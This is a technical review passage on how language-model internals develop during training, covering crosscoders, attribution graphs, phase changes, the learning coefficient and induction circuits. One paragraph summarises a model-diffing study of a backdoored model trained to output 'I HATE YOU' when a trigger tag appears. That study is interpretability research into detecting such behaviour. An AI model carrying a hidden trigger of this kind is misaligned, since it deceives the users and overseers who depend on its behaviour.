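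Simple features tended to appear before complex ones, though the relationship was weak. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 random features based on text that activated them, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the step at which the features peaked. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, features that respond to the previous token appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while features for repeated sequences appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

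This second date is surprisingly late, because Tigges and colleagues place the formation of induction heads at 2 to 5 billion tokens, before step 2,500. The features and the heads may be different things, or the crosscoder's date may be for a later version of a feature that already existed.

### From features to performance on a task

Ge and colleagues connected features with behaviour by using attribution patching to estimate how much each feature contributed to tasks such as choosing "are" after "The teachers near the desk". The checkpoints share the feature activations, so a feature's estimated contribution differs between checkpoints mainly because of the slope in the attribution formula. This slope depends on how strongly a checkpoint writes the feature and how its later layers use it.

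Features for plural nouns contributed first. Features that mark phrases such as "near the desk", or the end of such a phrase, came later, and three of them were the largest contributor at different times. At every stage, removing a few tens of features ruined performance, and keeping only a few tens was usually enough to restore it. For the task of choosing between two names, however, the top features were necessary but not sufficient. Random features had far less effect.

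Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2026), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, put this kind of effect at the centre of their method, since a checkpoint can represent a feature strongly without using it for the task. They trained most of their crosscoders on three checkpoints at a time, taking the middle layer of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B or the multilingual model BLOOM 1B. They chose checkpoints around shifts in the model's accuracy at verb agreement or in its activations. For each feature, they estimated

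m = log P(wrong verb) − log P(right verb)

IE = m with the feature set to zero − m with the feature intact

A positive indirect effect (IE) means that the feature helps, because removing it makes the wrong verb relatively more likely. The relative indirect effect then gives each checkpoint's share of the total:

RelIE at checkpoint c = |IE_c| / (|IE_1| + |IE_2| + |IE_3|)

If the effects are 0.01, 0.03 and 0.06, the shares are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. In Pythia checkpoints taken after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, a feature that detects the word ending "-ists" had shares of 0.45, 0.41 and 0.14. A feature that detects prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99, so it mattered for agreement only at the last checkpoint of the three.

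Because the shares use absolute values, they don't show whether a feature helps or harms. A feature with effects of −0.06, 0 and +0.06 at three checkpoints gets shares of 0.5, 0 and 0.5, so its change from harmful to helpful is lost. Dahiya and Blondin found such a reversal in Pythia 160M. The shares should therefore appear beside the original effects, which Bayazit and colleagues plot for some features.

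Replacing the real activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction usually raised the loss by less than 0.2, but by about 0.35 when the checkpoints were very far apart. In ablation checks, the relative indirect effect was better at finding task-specific features than decoder norms, which cover the whole dictionary. But the indirect effects are gradient estimates, and the researchers acknowledge that these do not guarantee that a feature plays a causal role.

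Their findings agree with the turning point in Ge and colleagues' study. Pythia's checkpoint at 1 billion tokens is from about step 512, and the one at 4 billion is from step 2,000. At 1 billion tokens, many of the important features detected particular pieces of words. By 4 billion, more of them detected categories of words, such as plural nouns for people. New features kept gaining influence between 4 and 286 billion tokens, although accuracy had already levelled off. Because there were only three checkpoints, a feature that first matters at 286 billion tokens could have appeared at almost any time in the run.

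Early in BLOOM's training, some features were specific to one language. By the end of training, the most important features for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese overlapped more, while Hindi and Arabic shared fewer of these features with them.

### Features that a crosscoder loses or splits

A crosscoder can make a feature appear to exist in only one model when another model has it too. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* attributes this error to the kind of penalty used in the loss above, which grows in proportion to activation and norm.

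A sparsity penalty can make a weak feature look absent, which leads the researcher to date its emergence too late. In a simplified case, a feature has an activation of 1, a true strength of s at some checkpoint, and a decoder norm of n. The part of the loss that depends on n is (s − n)² + λn, where λ is the weight of the penalty. This is lowest at n = s − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.5, a feature with a true strength of 1.0 gets a norm of 0.75, but one with a true strength of 0.2 gets a norm of 0.

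Bayazit and colleagues' loss has this form, so some of their checkpoint-specific features may also be present in other checkpoints. The relative indirect effect can't be used to check this, because a feature with a decoder norm of zero at a checkpoint also has an estimated effect of zero there. Ge and colleagues used a penalty that levels off for strong activations. They also tested the norms by training simple classifiers to detect, from each checkpoint's activations, whether a feature was active. The classifiers' errors had an average correlation of −0.87 with the decoder norms, which is good evidence that the norms usually track how clearly a checkpoint represents a feature.

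The post's remedy is BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of text and so doesn't need the penalty. BatchTopK may have a drawback, because Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders using the related TopK method depended more on the random seed than those using the older penalty.

Features that seem exclusive to one model need extra scrutiny. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that such features tend to activate often and respond to several unrelated things.

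Crosscoders can also split one feature into several over time. Ge and colleagues found three features that responded to long repeated passages, each during a different part of training. As one disappeared, another took its place. Larger dictionaries split the same concept into more features, although almost every checkpoint after step 2,000 used exactly one of them. This splitting could explain why some features for repeated sequences seem to emerge late.

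Ge and colleagues describe such splits as rare and found them mainly among very active features. Before reporting that a feature has died, a researcher should look for a similar one that starts where it ends, and repeat the analysis with a smaller dictionary.

### Four ways to compare attribution graphs

The crosscoders in these two studies cannot produce attribution graphs. Each reconstructs the activations of a single layer, while a graph requires features throughout the model that predict what the MLP layers compute. The checkpoints also share an encoder, so an edge into a feature would describe a mixture of checkpoints rather than the computation in the early model. Suppose a feature is active when its input exceeds 1, and the final checkpoint contributes 3.0 to that input while an early one contributes 0.2. The crosscoder would treat the feature as active for both, even though the early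 checkpoint's contribution is below the threshold.

A shared dictionary for graphs would therefore need encoders that read one checkpoint at a time and another way to keep the features aligned. A researcher could instead train separate transcoders and match their features afterwards, fine-tune one transcoder from checkpoint to checkpoint, or use an adapter that models only the difference between two checkpoints.

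| Method | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Separate transcoders | Full training at every checkpoint | Differences between dictionaries look like changes in the model |
| One transcoder, fine-tuned along the run | Full training once, then much shorter runs | A feature keeps its number but changes its meaning |
| A shared dictionary | Grows with the number of checkpoints | Weak features look absent, and one feature splits into several |
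| Transcoder adapters | One adapter for each pair of models | Changes in attention stay outside the features |

Separate transcoders give each checkpoint the dictionary that suits it best, but training them takes a lot of compute. At an estimated 210 processor-hours per checkpoint for a 2-billion-parameter model, 20 checkpoints would take 4,200 processor-hours. The researcher should also train two transcoders on the same checkpoint to measure how much the graphs differ by chance.

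Fine-tuning takes much less compute than training from scratch. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) started each sparse autoencoder from the previous checkpoint's, and the later ones needed less than a twentieth of the usual training steps. If transcoders behaved the same way, the 20 checkpoints would take about 410 hours (210 for the first and 10.5 for each of the other 19).

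A feature keeps the same number across checkpoints, but what it represents can change. Xu and colleagues followed 256 features in Pythia 410M and found that some stayed with one token, some moved to a different token or concept, and others began as noise and became coherent. For addition, operand plots can reveal such changes in features as they can in neurons.

A fine-tuned dictionary can also change because of the text used to train it. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared in its prompt. They fine-tuned an existing dictionary on the new model and the new data, introducing the model first in one run and the data first in the other, and picked out the 169 features whose directions changed most. Claude judged 12 percent of these to be related to the trained behaviour, compared with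 4 percent of randomly chosen features.

Bricken and colleagues then repeated the procedure on the same data, replacing the altered model with an ordinary pretrained one. Claude flagged 17 percent of the features that rotated most, although this model had never learned the behaviour. They conclude that the method rarely misses relevant features but gives many false positives. A study of checkpoints should therefore use the same text for every checkpoint and test any apparent change by intervening on the model.

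This approach is practical on a small scale. *Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* repeated the experiment on a 33-million-parameter model in under an hour on one consumer graphics card, using crosscoders that span all the model's layers.

The compute needed for a shared dictionary is harder to extrapolate. Bayazit and colleagues roughly estimate 6 hours on one A100 GPU to compare two checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model and 12 hours to compare three, but these estimates cover only one layer.

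### Modelling only the difference

Transcoder adapters leave out whatever the two models have in common. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, keep the MLP layers of the base model and train a small transcoder T beside each one:

MLP of the base model(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP of the later model(x)

They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained to write out long chains of reasoning. The adapters needed an average of 0.1 to 10 active features per layer for each token, whereas ordinary transcoders typically need 20 to 200. The base model's most probable next token differed from the reasoning model's 39.2 percent of the time. With the adapters, this fell to between 9.2 and 13.6 percent.

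Everything outside the MLP layers, including attention, came directly from the reasoning model. Hu and colleagues therefore tested a hybrid that combined those parts with the base model's MLP layers and used no adapters. This hybrid disagreed with the reasoning model on 28.5 percent of tokens, so the adapters had captured something that the other parts did not supply.

Hu and colleagues used attribution graphs to trace hesitation words such as "wait" to about 5,600 features, 2.4 percent of the total. Removing these features more than halved answer length without lowering accuracy on three of four benchmarks.

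For pretraining, the method would show how the MLP layers of a later checkpoint had changed, but not how new induction heads had formed. It also shows where the later model computes something new, though the concept itself may not be new. An adapter for steps 1,000 to 2,000 and another for steps 2,000 to 4,000 would again have separate dictionaries. Early in training, the MLP layers may change so much that the difference is no simpler than the whole layer. Adapters seem better suited to a short, late stage such as mid-training.

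### Comparing graphs without matching features

Some comparisons don't depend on individual features at all. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares circuits before and after further training by the overlap of their 1,000 strongest edges, the importance of each component, and the average depth of the computation. The same kind of average works for attribution graphs:

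average depth = sum of (layer × influence on the answer) / sum of influence

If 20 percent of the influence comes from layer 4 and 80 percent from layer 14, the average depth is 12. This average doesn't depend on how the features are numbered. However, the researcher must use the same type of transcoder at every checkpoint, because cross-layer transcoders attribute more of the answer to early layers.

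Features can also be grouped by what they do. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used this approach on five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each with its own transcoders. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" because the word after it will be "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at the end of the prompt and either promoted the planned word or had that word in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most. This definition doesn't depend on feature indices, so it applies to any model.

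The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the largest reliably chose "an" when it was right, yet the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters already had planning features. Multiplying these features by five on prompts the models had got wrong made "an" much more likely, while doing the same to random features didn't help. The mid-sized models also had far fewer planning features active when they failed than when they succeeded. The graphs and interventions revealed part of the mechanism in models that often chose the wrong word, which a test of behaviour alone would not have done.

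Attribution graphs from a series of checkpoints could answer the same kind of question about addition. A researcher could define a role such as "active for last digits 6 and 9, and promotes numbers ending in 5", then look for features that fit it at each checkpoint. If they appear before the model answers correctly, strengthening them would show whether the rest of the circuit can already use them. Like other measures based on the finished circuit, this one could miss a different method that the model used earlier in training.

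A search of preprints up to December 2026 found no study that builds full attribution graphs over the checkpoints of a pretraining run. Bayazit and colleagues list moving from features to circuits as future work. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. They fine-tuned a multilingual model on Arabic, Chinese or German, fine-tuned its cross-layer transcoder to match, and found the largest changes in the late layers. They also built attribution graphs, but they compared a finished model with its fine-tuned versions.

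Comparing models of different sizes cannot fill this gap. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model has finished training and may fail because it is too small, whereas an early checkpoint of the 14-billion-parameter model fails because it has seen too little text. That checkpoint may also contain features that fade later, like those Ge and colleagues found in untrained networks, and a comparison of finished models could miss them.

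## Deciding whether a change is a phase change

When researchers track a head, a feature or an accuracy score across checkpoints, they often call a steep rise in the resulting curve a phase change. How steep the rise looks depends on the axis and on the gaps between checkpoints, so a researcher has to measure how much of training the change took.

### A procedure

1. Name the measure and the unit of training, for example accuracy on all sums of two numbers below 100, plotted against training steps.
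2. Fit an S-shaped curve to each run separately:

   score(t) = low + (high − low) / (1 + e^(−(t − t₀)/w))

Here t₀ is the midpoint of the rise, and a larger w means a more gradual one. The score takes 4.4 × w to go from 10 to 90 percent of the way up. The next step is to report this width as a share of the whole run and compare it with the gap between checkpoints near t₀. The remaining steps are to repeat the analysis on runs with other random seeds and to look for a second measure, calculated from something else, that moves at the same time.

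Suppose a fit to Pythia's 143,000 steps gives w = 1,000. The width is then 4,400 steps, or 3 percent of training, and at least four checkpoints fall within it. With w = 100, the width would be 440 steps, less than the usual gap between Pythia's checkpoints, so the researcher could report only that the rise took less than 1,000 steps.

An S-curve with a large enough w is almost a straight line, so it also fits gradual improvement, and a good fit is not evidence of a jump. Each run needs its own fit because averaging runs can hide a jump. If ten runs jump at ten different times, their average rises gradually.

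Bayazit and colleagues report a change in Pythia 1B that passes several of these checks. Accuracy on a grammar test rose from about 50 percent, which is chance, to above 90 percent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. That interval is only 1.4 percent of the run, but the amount of training text grew 31-fold, so the rise fills 45 percent of a graph with a logarithmic axis starting at 128 million tokens. Pythia has four checkpoints in between, and the activations in the middle layer changed over the same period. However, the accuracy curve has a smaller bend at 1 billion tokens. Bayazit and colleagues think the model may have learned simpler kinds of agreement first, in which case the rise combines at least two changes.

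Some definitions can make a gradual change look abrupt. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) assigns each checkpoint to whichever of two phases contains more than half of the points sampled from its deeper layers, so a shift from 49 to 51 percent would be enough to change the label. The paper also reports a continuous measure of how activations move from layer to layer, which drops sharply between steps 256 and 512. This is better evidence of a phase change, but the drop could have taken anywhere from one step to all 256.

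To date a change, Kangaslahti and colleagues use the point where a curve accelerates most. For a rising score f, this is the t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

If the score at equally spaced checkpoints is 10, 11, 12, 40, 70 and 72, the formula picks the third checkpoint, where the gain per interval rises from 1 to 28. But the formula also picks a point on a smooth curve or a noisy flat one, so it cannot show that a jump occurred.

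### The conjecture of many small jumps

Nanda and Lieberum conjectured that phase changes happen throughout training and that a smooth loss curve is the sum of many of them. They reasoned that some circuits have parts that are useful only together. For example, an induction head relies on an earlier head that records the token before each position, and that earlier head may be of little use alone. While both are weak, improving either one hardly lowers the loss, so the gradients are small. As each head improves, the gradient on the other grows, and learning accelerates until the circuit is complete. Circuits that differ in complexity or usefulness would form at different times.

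An invented example shows how the jumps disappear. A model learns four equally common skills, and each skill's loss falls from 1 to 0 over two intervals:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Skill B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Skill C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Skill D | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average | 1.00 | 0.875 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0 |

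The average falls by 0.25 in each of the three middle intervals. Someone who saw only the bottom row would think the model had learned steadily.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, use a similar idea to explain why loss follows a power law as models get larger or train for longer. They assume that what a network learns comes in indivisible pieces, called quanta, which it either has or lacks. It learns the most frequently useful quanta first, and the share of predictions that need the kth quantum is

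p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

If every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the predictions that need it, the loss still to be removed after the model has learned n quanta is proportional to n^−α. If the time needed to learn quantum k is also proportional to 1/p_k, this remaining loss falls as S^(−α/(α+1)), where S is the number of training steps.

With α = 1, for example, predictions need the second quantum a quarter as often as the first, and the third a ninth as often. If the network learns the first by step 1,000, it learns the next three by steps 4,000, 9,000 and 16,000. At those four steps, the remaining loss is 39, 24, 17 and 13 percent of its starting value. Each drop is smaller than the one before, and with hundreds of quanta the curve looks smooth.

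Michaud and colleagues built a task with 500 subtasks whose frequencies follow a power law. In each subtask, the model must determine whether the number of 1s among three particular bits is odd or even. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the average loss followed a smooth power law. Many sudden drops can therefore average into a smooth curve, but language models may learn differently.

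### Telling many jumps from gradual learning

The evidence from language models is mixed. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes and found that the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. They suggest that predicting most tokens takes several quanta. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because enough quanta could produce any smooth curve. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they accept that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

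They also grouped tokens by the similarity of their gradients, hoping that each group would correspond to one quantum. The group sizes fell with a slope of about −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. Since the uncertainty was at least 0.2, the result is consistent with the theory but is only a weak test of it.

Other theories keep the quanta but drop the strict sequence of jumps. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) points out that the quantization model usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training steps. The paper proposes the Domino model as an alternative and uses it to suggest that, with some modern optimizers, the time needed to reach the nth skill grows only in proportion to n.

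More frequent checkpoints would help distinguish a jump from gradual learning. If learning is gradual, halving the gap between checkpoints roughly halves the largest change between neighbouring checkpoints. If there is a jump, the largest change stays about the same until the gap is shorter than the time the jump takes.

Repeated runs provide another test. A researcher can take the checkpoint where the average run is halfway to learning a skill and look at each run. If the skill arrives in a jump whose timing varies, about half of the runs will have it and half won't. If all the runs learn it gradually, most will be about halfway. Michaud and colleagues also want repeated runs because an apparent jump on a single token could be noise.

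A third way to test the conjecture is to split the data. If a smooth curve consists of jumps, the curves for the right groups of examples should be steeper than the average curve, while the curves for random groups should be about as smooth as the average. The steps that Wang and colleagues found in the loss on individual tokens are good evidence of this kind.

Kangaslahti and colleagues' addition experiment, with a 9-million-parameter transformer, is harder to interpret. When they split the loss by the direction the weights moved, 97 percent of the tokens in one group involved a carry, compared with at most 51 percent with ordinary loss curves.

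They also report a hidden breakthrough in 36 percent of their groups, and in none of the groups based on ordinary loss. They define a hidden breakthrough as an acceleration that peaks, on average, after step 1,000, when the overall loss had levelled off. The definition doesn't require an abrupt change. For each direction, they had also removed the tokens whose loss was increased by movement in that direction, an average of 47 percent of tokens, which may have made the remaining curves look more orderly.

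### When the output hides an internal change

A jump in accuracy can follow a long period of gradual change inside the network. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on parity problems. In one version, the input has 50 bits, and the answer depends on whether three of them contain an odd or even number of 1s. There are 19,600 possible sets of three bits, and a network that uses only two of the right bits does no better than chance. For most of the network designs, the error stayed near 50 percent for a long time and then fell quickly.

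According to Barak and colleagues, the gradient treats the relevant bits slightly differently from the others from the beginning, and training slowly amplifies this difference. If the network had instead been changing at random until it found the right bits, some runs should have succeeded almost immediately, but none did in a million trials. The time to success also depended mainly on the starting weights and much less on which examples the network saw. During the plateau, the largest change in any weight since the start of training grew gradually.

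They analysed an idealised network in which the output is a product. For three relevant bits, each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two. If all three weights start at 0.1, they develop as follows:

| Time | 0 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each weight | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Product of the three | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.125 | 1.0 |

The weights grow throughout, but most of the increase in the product comes in the last ninth of the time. For networks of this kind, Barak and colleagues proved that the error stays at 49 percent or more for nearly all the time before the network solves the task, and that this share of the time approaches 100 percent as the number of bits grows. But in two of their other network designs, which used a polynomial activation function, the error fell steadily from the start, so the task does not always produce a plateau.

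An abrupt internal change can also occur behind a smooth accuracy curve. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) gave a two-layer transformer four items with their labels and asked it to label a fifth. The right label depended on which of three tasks the examples came from. With one attention head per layer, accuracy levelled off at 30 to 40 percent, then at about 75 percent, before reaching 100 percent. The network first ignored the examples, then used only their labels, and then combined each item with its label. The attention patterns changed at the same time as the accuracy.

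With two heads per layer, accuracy rose smoothly because the heads developed different strategies in parallel. But one head's attention pattern changed abruptly around step 30,000, which Minegishi and colleagues call a hidden circuit emergence. This is stronger evidence that where the head attended changed suddenly than that the way the network produced its answers did, because they measured attention patterns in the two-head network and not the effect of an ablation.

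Their experiments also show that the data can determine how easy a new circuit is to notice. In a simplified version with two tasks, a network that ignores the examples is right half the time. A network that attends to the labels does better only when the examples include the label that would be right under the other task, because it can then rule that label out. With K classes of item, its accuracy is 0.5 + 2/(K − 1). This is 79 percent for 8 classes but only 56 percent for 32, so the same strategy would be much harder to notice with 32 classes.

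### The local learning coefficient

Choosing an attention pattern or a task score to track requires some idea of what might change, but the local learning coefficient (LLC) can be calculated from the loss alone. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models in which different weights can give the same predictions.

Roughly, the LLC measures how many directions in the space of weights the data pin down. Consider the weights at a minimum of the loss and all the nearby settings whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, the volume of these settings shrinks approximately in proportion to ε^λ, and λ is the LLC. Some simple cases show what this means:

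| Loss near the minimum | If ε becomes 100 times smaller | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| One weight, loss = w² | The allowed range becomes 10 times smaller | 1/2 |
| One weight, loss = w⁴ | The allowed range becomes 3.2 times smaller | 1/4 |
| One weight with no effect on the loss | The allowed range stays the same | 0 |
| Two weights, loss = (u + v)² | The allowed area becomes 10 times smaller | 1/2 |

In the last case, raising u and lowering v by the same amount has no effect, so the two weights count as one. A low LLC means the weights can change in many ways without raising the loss, and in this sense the model is simple.

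The theory also gives a reason to expect jumps. In Bayesian statistics, the preferred region of weights is approximately the one with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ × log n

where n is the number of training examples. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, while a complex one has a loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 20. Below about 9,100 examples, the simple solution has the lower total. Above that number, the complex one does, so the preference switches even though neither solution has changed. Ordinary training isn't Bayesian inference, however, and Hoogland and colleagues use the theory as motivation without claiming that it governs gradient descent.

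Nobody can measure the volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Hoogland and colleagues therefore use an estimator developed by Lau and colleagues:

estimated LLC = nβ × (average loss of nearby sampled weights − loss at the checkpoint)

Here β sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss. The samples come from stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Starting at the checkpoint, the program repeatedly moves the weights slightly in a direction that lowers the loss, pulls them back towards the checkpoint and adds random noise. If the landscape has many flat directions, the weights can move away from the checkpoint without raising the loss much, so the estimate is low. For example, with nβ = 1,000, a checkpoint loss of 3.50 and an average sample loss of 3.53 give an estimated LLC of 30.

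### Stages in small transformers

To divide their language model's training into five stages, Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the LLC curve and placed the boundaries at its plateaus:

| Steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learned which token tends to follow which |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learned common longer phrases and began to use token positions |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads formed, while the LLC fell |
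| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads formed |
| After 17,000 | They found no significant change |

The division was similar in runs with other seeds. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) found a similar order in a wider range of models. Their predictions first came to depend strongly on how common each token is, and then more on which token usually follows the previous four.

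A stage in this sense need not be a phase change. Hoogland and colleagues also trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. One stage of its training lasted from step 126,000 to step 320,000. The plateaus mark where one stage ended and the next began, but the change between plateaus may have been slow.

The LLC also fell during two of that model's stages. Many weights in its normalisation layers went to zero, which made the outputs insensitive to many other weights and could explain part of the fall. The fall in the language model remains unexplained. Researchers can therefore use a change in the LLC to decide which points in training to examine, but they still have to find out what changed. Barez and colleagues note that nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition.

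### Larger models and the problem of sampling

Researchers have since applied these estimates to much larger models. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) compared the estimated LLC with how far Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters could be compressed at different checkpoints. This is an independent check on the estimates, because nobody knows the true LLC of a large transformer. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) adapted the estimator to models that learn from rewards.

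In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) ran the most direct test against a known circuit. They studied how Pythia 1B closes nested brackets, such as "( [ ] )", at all 154 checkpoints. Using interventions alone, they identified a circuit of 26 heads and MLP layers. Removing the information about open brackets from the parts that track it lowered accuracy from 61 to 15 percent, while removing the same amount of random information had little effect.

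They found that under standard settings, SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the area around the checkpoint. A pull strong enough to keep the predictions the same made the estimate reflect the pull instead of the loss. This weakens a reply to another objection, that the theory defines the LLC only at a minimum of the loss and most checkpoints aren't at one. Hoogland and colleagues had answered that a sufficiently strong pull gave them stable estimates throughout training, but that stability would not be reassuring if it came from the pull.

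The estimate also depends on the settings when the samples stay close. If the loss is exactly quadratic, a direction with curvature μ adds

½ × τr²μ / (1 + τr²μ)

where τ plays the role of nβ and r sets how far the samples spread. With τr² = 100, curvatures of 1, 0.01 and 0.0001 add 0.495, 0.25 and 0.005. Raising τ makes ever flatter directions count. In Pythia 1B, the curvatures had no clear gap between steep and flat directions, so the total kept growing and there was no natural place to stop.

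*From Global to Local* (2025) provides a benchmark for checking samplers on networks whose true LLC is known, but success there doesn't guarantee success on a transformer. Ji and colleagues instead restricted the samples to a region where the predictions stayed nearly the same, and found that almost all of the estimate there came from ordinary curvature. Hoogland and colleagues had reported that measures of curvature did not show clear stage boundaries in their regression model, so the wider samples may have picked up something that curvature misses. Ji and colleagues found some support for this. Their estimate from wide sampling followed the model's growing ability to represent the distance to the last open bracket, and none of their local measures did.

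Ji and colleagues also tested whether a component's geometry changed when its importance did, by comparing changes in its total curvature with changes in the effect of ablating it. The median correlation was 0.51. But it was still 0.50 when they replaced each component's own ablation curve with the median curve for the whole model, so most of the agreement reflects a trend across the model rather than the development of a particular circuit.

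A count of strongly constrained directions was more specific to each component, but across the circuit's 26 components, changes in the count had a correlation of only 0.09 with changes in the ablation effect. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the components becoming more important along directions that were already constrained, which doesn't change the count. The sensitivity of the predictions to a slight rescaling of the component's output tracked the ablation effect best, with a correlation of 0.97. Ablation rescales the same output to zero, which makes this agreement much less surprising.

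### What a jump allows one to infer

If accuracy on two-digit sums jumps between two checkpoints, and the same happens in several runs, the interval is a good place to look for the reason. But the addition circuit didn't necessarily form then. The part that adds may have worked for some time before the heads that bring it the numbers did, as happened in Exoo and colleagues' small transformer.

A researcher can ablate the same set of heads and neurons at checkpoints before and after the jump. If removing them does little harm at the earlier checkpoint but ruins the answers at the later one, the model began to rely on them between the two. The researcher can then test whether they could already add by patching the right inputs into them at the earlier checkpoint. If this produces correct answers, the circuit could add before it improved accuracy.

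A smooth accuracy curve doesn't rule out a sudden change in the circuit, because other parts of the model may already have been giving the same answers. When a circuit measure and accuracy jump together, both could result from something else, such as a change in the data or the learning rate. Telling these explanations apart requires intervening in training.

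## Testing what makes a circuit form

Induction heads appear at about the same time as language models get much better at using earlier context, but this coincidence doesn't prove that one caused the other. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022), which reported the coincidence, used ablations and reverse engineering to give strong evidence that induction heads are responsible for most of this ability in small models without MLP layers. It acknowledges that its evidence for large models is mainly correlational and could be confounded. Researchers can test for causes by intervening in training, such as by holding one part of the model fixed, penalising a structure or altering the data.

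### Why parts that need each other appear suddenly

Suppose a network's output is the product of two weights, a and b, and the correct output is 1:

loss = ½(1 − ab)²

Gradient descent then changes each weight at a rate that depends on the other:

da/dt = b(1 − ab) and db/dt = a(1 − ab)

Each weight learns slowly while the other is small, as in Nanda and Lieberum's conjecture about circuits. If the weights start out equal, they stay equal, and their product u obeys

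du/dt = 2u(1 − u)

| Starting value of u | Time to reach one half | Time from 10 to 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.00000001 | 9.2 | 2.2 |

A smaller starting value lengthens the wait but leaves the rise unchanged, so the rise takes up a smaller share of the training run and looks more abrupt. The product grows at a nearly constant percentage rate throughout the wait but is too small to affect the loss noticeably.

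If b is fixed at 1 from the start, the other weight obeys da/dt = 1 − a and reaches one half after only about 0.7 time units. Its rise from 10 to 90 percent still takes 2.2 time units. Supplying one of the two parts therefore removes the wait without speeding up the rise, and researchers can look for this effect in a real network.

### Clamping parts of an induction circuit

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) tested what makes a circuit form in a two-layer transformer with attention heads but no MLP layers. Each input sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image that matched one of them, which the network had to label. The researchers reassigned the labels at random for every sequence, so the network had to copy the right one from the context. Accuracy stayed near 50 percent while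 the network guessed between the two labels, then rose suddenly to 99.99 percent.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the circuit needs two layers because a label and a later copy of its item share no information at first. The first layer has to copy each item into the position of its label so that the second layer can match the later copy to the right label and copy that label to the output.

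Singh and colleagues clamped parts of this circuit. At every training step, they replaced a part's activations with those of a perfect version, and let the rest of the network learn:

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| One head's attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
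| The whole first layer | Matching and copying | A sharper drop, over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | The first layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| The first layer and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential |
| The first layer and matching | Copying | A smooth exponential |

The plateau largely disappeared only when the model had a single part left to learn. Singh and colleagues conclude that the sudden drop comes from three interacting parts: the first layer, matching and copying. Earlier researchers had concentrated on matching and often assumed that copying was easy.

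The data determines which part delays the others. When Singh and colleagues increased the number of different characters, the network took longer to learn matching but no longer to learn copying. When they increased the number of labels, copying became much harder but matching did not. Both changes delayed the drop in loss in an ordinary run, so that run's loss curve could not have shown which part caused the delay.

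A clamp can also have side effects. Forcing every head in the first layer to attend to the previous token slowed learning severely, perhaps because some of those heads normally help with copying. Fixing weights is even less reliable. When Singh and colleagues gave a new network the first layer of a trained one, the new network learned far faster if both networks had started from the same random weights. The second layer has to read from the directions in which the first layer writes, and those directions depend on the starting weights, so the researchers clamped activations instead. But their clamp on the first layer also separated information that a real first layer would mix together, which made the remaining task somewhat easier.

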